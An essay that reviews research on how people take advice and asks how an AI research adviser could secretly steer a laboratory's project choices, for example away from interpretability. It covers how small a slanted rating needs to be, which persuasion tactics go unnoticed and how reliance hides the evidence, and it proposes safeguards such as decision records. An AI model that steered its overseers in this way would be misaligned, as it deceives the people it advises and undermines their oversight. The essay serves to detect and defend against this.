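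People rely on advice more when a task is hard. In *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice*, Gino and Moore (2007) had participants guess strangers' weights from photographs. Participants relied on advice too little when the photographs were clear and too much when they were blurred. Bailey and colleagues found that when advisers were described neutrally, people also took more advice on uncertain or subjective questions than on questions with one correct answer.

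People who are sure of their first answer take less advice, and people tend to prefer advisers who sound sure. In a 2004 experiment by Price and Stone, two financial advisers were right equally often, but people preferred the one who gave overconfident probabilities over the one who gave more moderate ones.

Choosing a research direction is hard and uncertain, so a laboratory will probably rely on advice more than these averages suggest. Even a skeptical researcher can be easy to steer when they rate two projects similarly. If a researcher rates the detector at 60% and the test questions at 50%, the adviser only has to lower the first rating by a little over ten points to reverse the ranking. If the researcher gives the advice a weight of 0.32, the adviser can do this by rating the detector just under 29%. At a weight of 0.48, a rating just under 39% is enough. An adviser the researcher trusts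 more can therefore tell a smaller lie, which is harder to catch by scoring its forecasts.

The average weight people give to advice can hide how individuals use it, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out. An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or that three in ten people adopt it and the rest ignore it.

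### Do people distrust algorithms?

Some studies find that people avoid algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

Other studies find that people rely more on advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm Appreciation*, 2019) gave people the same numerical advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In one experiment, participants moved on average 45% of the way from their own estimate to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people.

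These results are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants generally didn't learn whether the advice was right before deciding how much to use it. Distrust seems to come largely from watching an algorithm fail. Research advice rarely fails visibly because rejected projects usually go untried. A laboratory could therefore trust a bad adviser for years.

In Logg and colleagues' study, national security professionals gave algorithms' advice less weight than ordinary participants did, which made their forecasts less accurate. A laboratory that ignored all advice to protect itself from a dishonest adviser would also lose the benefit of honest advice.

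### Does disclosing a conflict of interest help?

An obvious safeguard is to tell people about an adviser's interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

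Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and the estimators they advised guessed about $14. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest was secret, and the estimators guessed about $17. When the estimators knew about the conflict, the advisers suggested about $24 and the estimators guessed about $18. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

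Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure may make advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, because the other person has been warned. Advisers may also exaggerate because they expect the other person to give their advice less weight and want to make up for it. An AI adviser could exaggerate for this second reason without feeling entitled to.

Later experiments found that how well disclosure works depends on the situation. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it tended to turn it down. This is good evidence in favor of disclosure rules for human professionals, but a model can't give up a preference it acquired in training.

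In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or when someone other than the adviser told them about the conflict. Researchers probably worry less about insulting a language model than a person, so this pressure may be weaker with AI.

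A laboratory would also have to know what to disclose. Anthropic's Fable 5 sometimes mentioned a possible conflict of interest when advising people about jobs at Anthropic, but a laboratory can't accurately warn people about a preference that nobody has found.

### Steering people toward a book

The most detailed recent test of biased AI advice concerned shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive from a real catalog. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models.

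| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI with instructions to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

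In the last column, anyone who reported no bias scores zero. Only 22% of the people whose AI openly promoted books noticed any bias, but those who did could usually say which books it favored. Labels and a warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

Hiding the promotion cut the AI's influence by about half, measured as the increase over the 20% expected by chance. A misleading research adviser would also have to choose between influencing more decisions and being harder to notice.

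Salvi and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of successful persuasion was adding caveats and warnings to the descriptions of unsponsored books, followed by describing those books in a flat, perfunctory way. When a model was promoting openly, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these findings are correlations. Still, the tactics match two of the invented adviser's methods, demanding more evidence for the detector and describing it more briefly.

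An auditor could count words and caveats across many recommendations, but when the models had to hide what they were doing, the gap in length shrank to 29 words and the gap in perfunctory descriptions fell from 42 percentage points to 8.

People largely stuck with their choices. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and gave everyone a second chance to swap their book for a dollar, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. A lab that learns of a bias halfway through a project may be just as reluctant to change course, especially if it has already hired people.

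Picking an e-book is a small decision, and the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. The experiment shows that AI can move choices between acceptable options without most people noticing. A laboratory choosing between two good projects faces the same kind of choice. The experiment doesn't show that people would accept a clearly worse option.

### Steering people toward a bad option

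In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary financial and emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Each person rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant that was neutral, had a hidden aim, or had both a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

People shifted toward a harmful option in about 60% of the financial cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with roughly a third with the neutral one. For emotional problems, the figures were about 42% and 13%. A hidden aim was enough to produce this effect, and adding a list of tactics made little difference.

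At least three-quarters of the people in every group called their assistant helpful. In the financial problems, 13% of those with the plain manipulative assistant and 29% of those whose assistant was also given manipulation tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Sabour and colleagues never asked about ulterior motives directly, and more people might have voiced suspicions if they had.

Manipulative language is a poor predictor of how much an adviser influences people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. Both sources favored one side. In one version, Gemini had a hidden goal and instructions to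 use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. In another, it had the same goal, but its instructions omitted those tactics and prohibited deception.

On public policy, 30.3% of Gemini's messages contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it was not. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. An auditor who searched an adviser's messages for guilt, fear or false urgency could therefore miss advice that worked about as well without them. Results differed on supplements, where the version not told to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences.

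Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes an early experiment in which an AI tried to mislead people making a business decision. Many participants noticed the attempt or found it when checking the model's work, while others accepted the advice without skepticism.

### Do experts do better?

None of these experiments had scientists choosing between research directions. The closest evidence comes from physicians, who are experts making difficult judgments, although in their case there is a correct answer.

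*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

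The physicians with flawed suggestions got the main diagnosis right 76.1% of the time, versus 90.5% for the others. The adjusted difference was 18 points. If all of it came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those cases was about 37 points lower. Consulting the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

Training did not prevent the errors, but every physician in the trial had received it, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. Sánchez (2026) makes this point in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that also covers several other experiments on physicians.

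In one study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was fictitious and made far more errors than real screening systems do, so these figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic. They are more relevant to an adviser that gives good advice until people trust it.

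An AI's omissions misled experts too. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, they typically found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. A laboratory might similarly overlook the six-week version of the detector because its adviser didn't mention it, even though its researchers could have thought of it themselves.

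Experts can also fail to use good advice. In another trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex cases, while those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that people have trouble telling when to accept advice if checking it takes as much work as solving the problem. That would explain how they can ignore good advice and follow bad advice, but the trial did not test this explanation.

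Hiring resembles choosing a research direction more closely in one way, since more than one option may be acceptable. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose candidates of different races at equal rates without AI, but followed a racially biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time.

### What scientists do now

Scientists are under growing pressure to use AI. According to Aiken et al. (2026), money is flowing to AI-driven research while funding for other research is under threat, and the incentive to publish as much as possible adds to the pressure.

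Some scientists carefully check what AI produces. Ai2, a research institute, interviewed 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). Several said they compared AI answers with the original papers. They worried about confident answers with subtle mistakes, and about tools that find only the studies supporting a favored hypothesis. Ai2 suggests testing whether research agents overlook contradictory evidence.

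These precautions are sensible, though a sample of 17 volunteers is too small to show how common they are. Comparing an answer with the cited papers would catch a false summary, but not a missing option or a slightly unfair ranking.

### Ranking the options first

Researchers could list and rank their own options before asking the AI. That would at least keep the AI's advice from determining which options they consider.

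In the standard experiment, people answer a question before seeing advice, and they still move a third to a half of the way toward the adviser's answer. But answering first seems to help compared with seeing the recommendation immediately. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs that make people think before using AI advice, including one that asks for their own answer first. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. People also tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so a busy laboratory might soon stop using them.

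A laboratory could also ask the AI for evidence about each option without a recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared these two approaches in an experiment with 290 people. Overall performance was the same, but people given recommendations required less evidence before deciding and made different kinds of mistakes. Experts were as susceptible to these effects as novices.

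That result is a reason not to judge the laboratory by its overall success. A researcher who would normally want two failed pilots before abandoning a detector might abandon it after one if the AI had already recommended abandoning it. The laboratory could make as many good choices as before while a growing share of its mistakes disfavored interpretability.

### Asking for a table or for the case against

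How a user asks for advice can also limit steering. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tested models whose instructions included a hint to favor a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. For two OpenAI models, it fell from 53% to zero.

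A table works well for flights because prices are facts, and seeing them side by side makes the expensive flight hard to defend. A table comparing the detector and the test questions would contain the AI's own estimates of difficulty and value, which it could slant. The laboratory could fill in what it knows, such as staff time and cost, and check the AI's estimates.

Some research with experts suggests that asking for the case against a recommendation can reduce its influence. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, asked car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after hearing someone else's figure. The figure influenced them less if they first had to give reasons why it might be wrong.

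The experts in that study had to think of the reasons themselves, and it may help less if the AI supplies them. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged an AI consultant's answers to specialist questions, and some received AI-written questions to guide their research. These guiding questions did not improve their judgments overall. Experts thought only half of those marked as high priority were likely to be useful, so better questions might have helped more.

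The laboratory's researchers should write their own case for the rejected project before seeing the AI's. A second AI can then add points they missed, much as critics help judges in debates, and the researchers can compare its arguments with their own.

### A record of each decision

Journals ask researchers to disclose that they used AI, but not which choices it influenced. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work so that others can check those choices. Almost nobody does this yet. The UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes a literature review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded what it had suggested or which suggestions the researchers had rejected.

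For prioritization advice, a useful record could contain:

- the options and the researchers' ranking before they consulted the AI
- the exact question, the version of the model and its full answer
- the final choice and the reasons for it
- any results that later became known, including other laboratories' results on the rejected option

The researchers need to write their first dated ranking before they see the advice, so that a later ranking will show any change even if they didn't notice it. Most people in the book experiment didn't notice the promotion, so asking them afterwards how the AI had influenced them would have revealed little.

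Suppose the record shows that, in the year's seven choices involving interpretability, researchers favored it four times before hearing the advice and only once after. In the other 43 choices, advice changed their minds equally often in each direction. This wouldn't prove that the adviser was dishonest, since it may have known more about interpretability, but it would give an auditor reason to examine its advice on that topic. The laboratory should keep the record from the adviser, because a steering adviser could use it to learn which arguments work.

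### How reliance hides the evidence

When a laboratory relies heavily on an AI's advice, misleading advice does more harm and is harder to detect. A laboratory that follows every recommendation gets no results from the projects the AI opposed, so it can't use them to check whether the AI was wrong.

Suppose researchers make seven choices a year that each include an interpretability project, and without advice they would choose that project half the time, or 3.5 times a year on average. The adviser recommends against it every time. If the adviser gave each project a 10% chance of success when the true chance was 80%, three projects would probably be enough to expose the adviser.

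| How often researchers follow advice they disagree with | Interpretability projects lost per year | Projects done against the advice per year | Time to complete three such projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.05 | 2.45 | 1.2 years |
| 60% | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 years |
| 90% | 3.15 | 0.35 | 8.6 years |
| 100% | 3.5 | 0 | never |

If reliance rises from 60% to 90%, the laboratory loses about one more interpretability project a year, but the evidence takes four times as long to collect. These times don't include how long the projects take to finish.

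Researchers tend to go against advice on the projects they feel most strongly about. These may be better than the average rejected project, so their success could make an honest adviser look too pessimistic. Pursuing a random sample of rejected projects avoids this problem.

The calculation also assumes that the researchers keep their own opinions. After several years of being told that interpretability is unpromising, they may rank it low before they ask, and would then be recorded as agreeing with the adviser. One early-career biologist told Ai2 about deliberately limiting AI use while learning skills to teach future students. A laboratory could similarly protect some independent judgment by getting a few of its first rankings each year from researchers who don't use the adviser.
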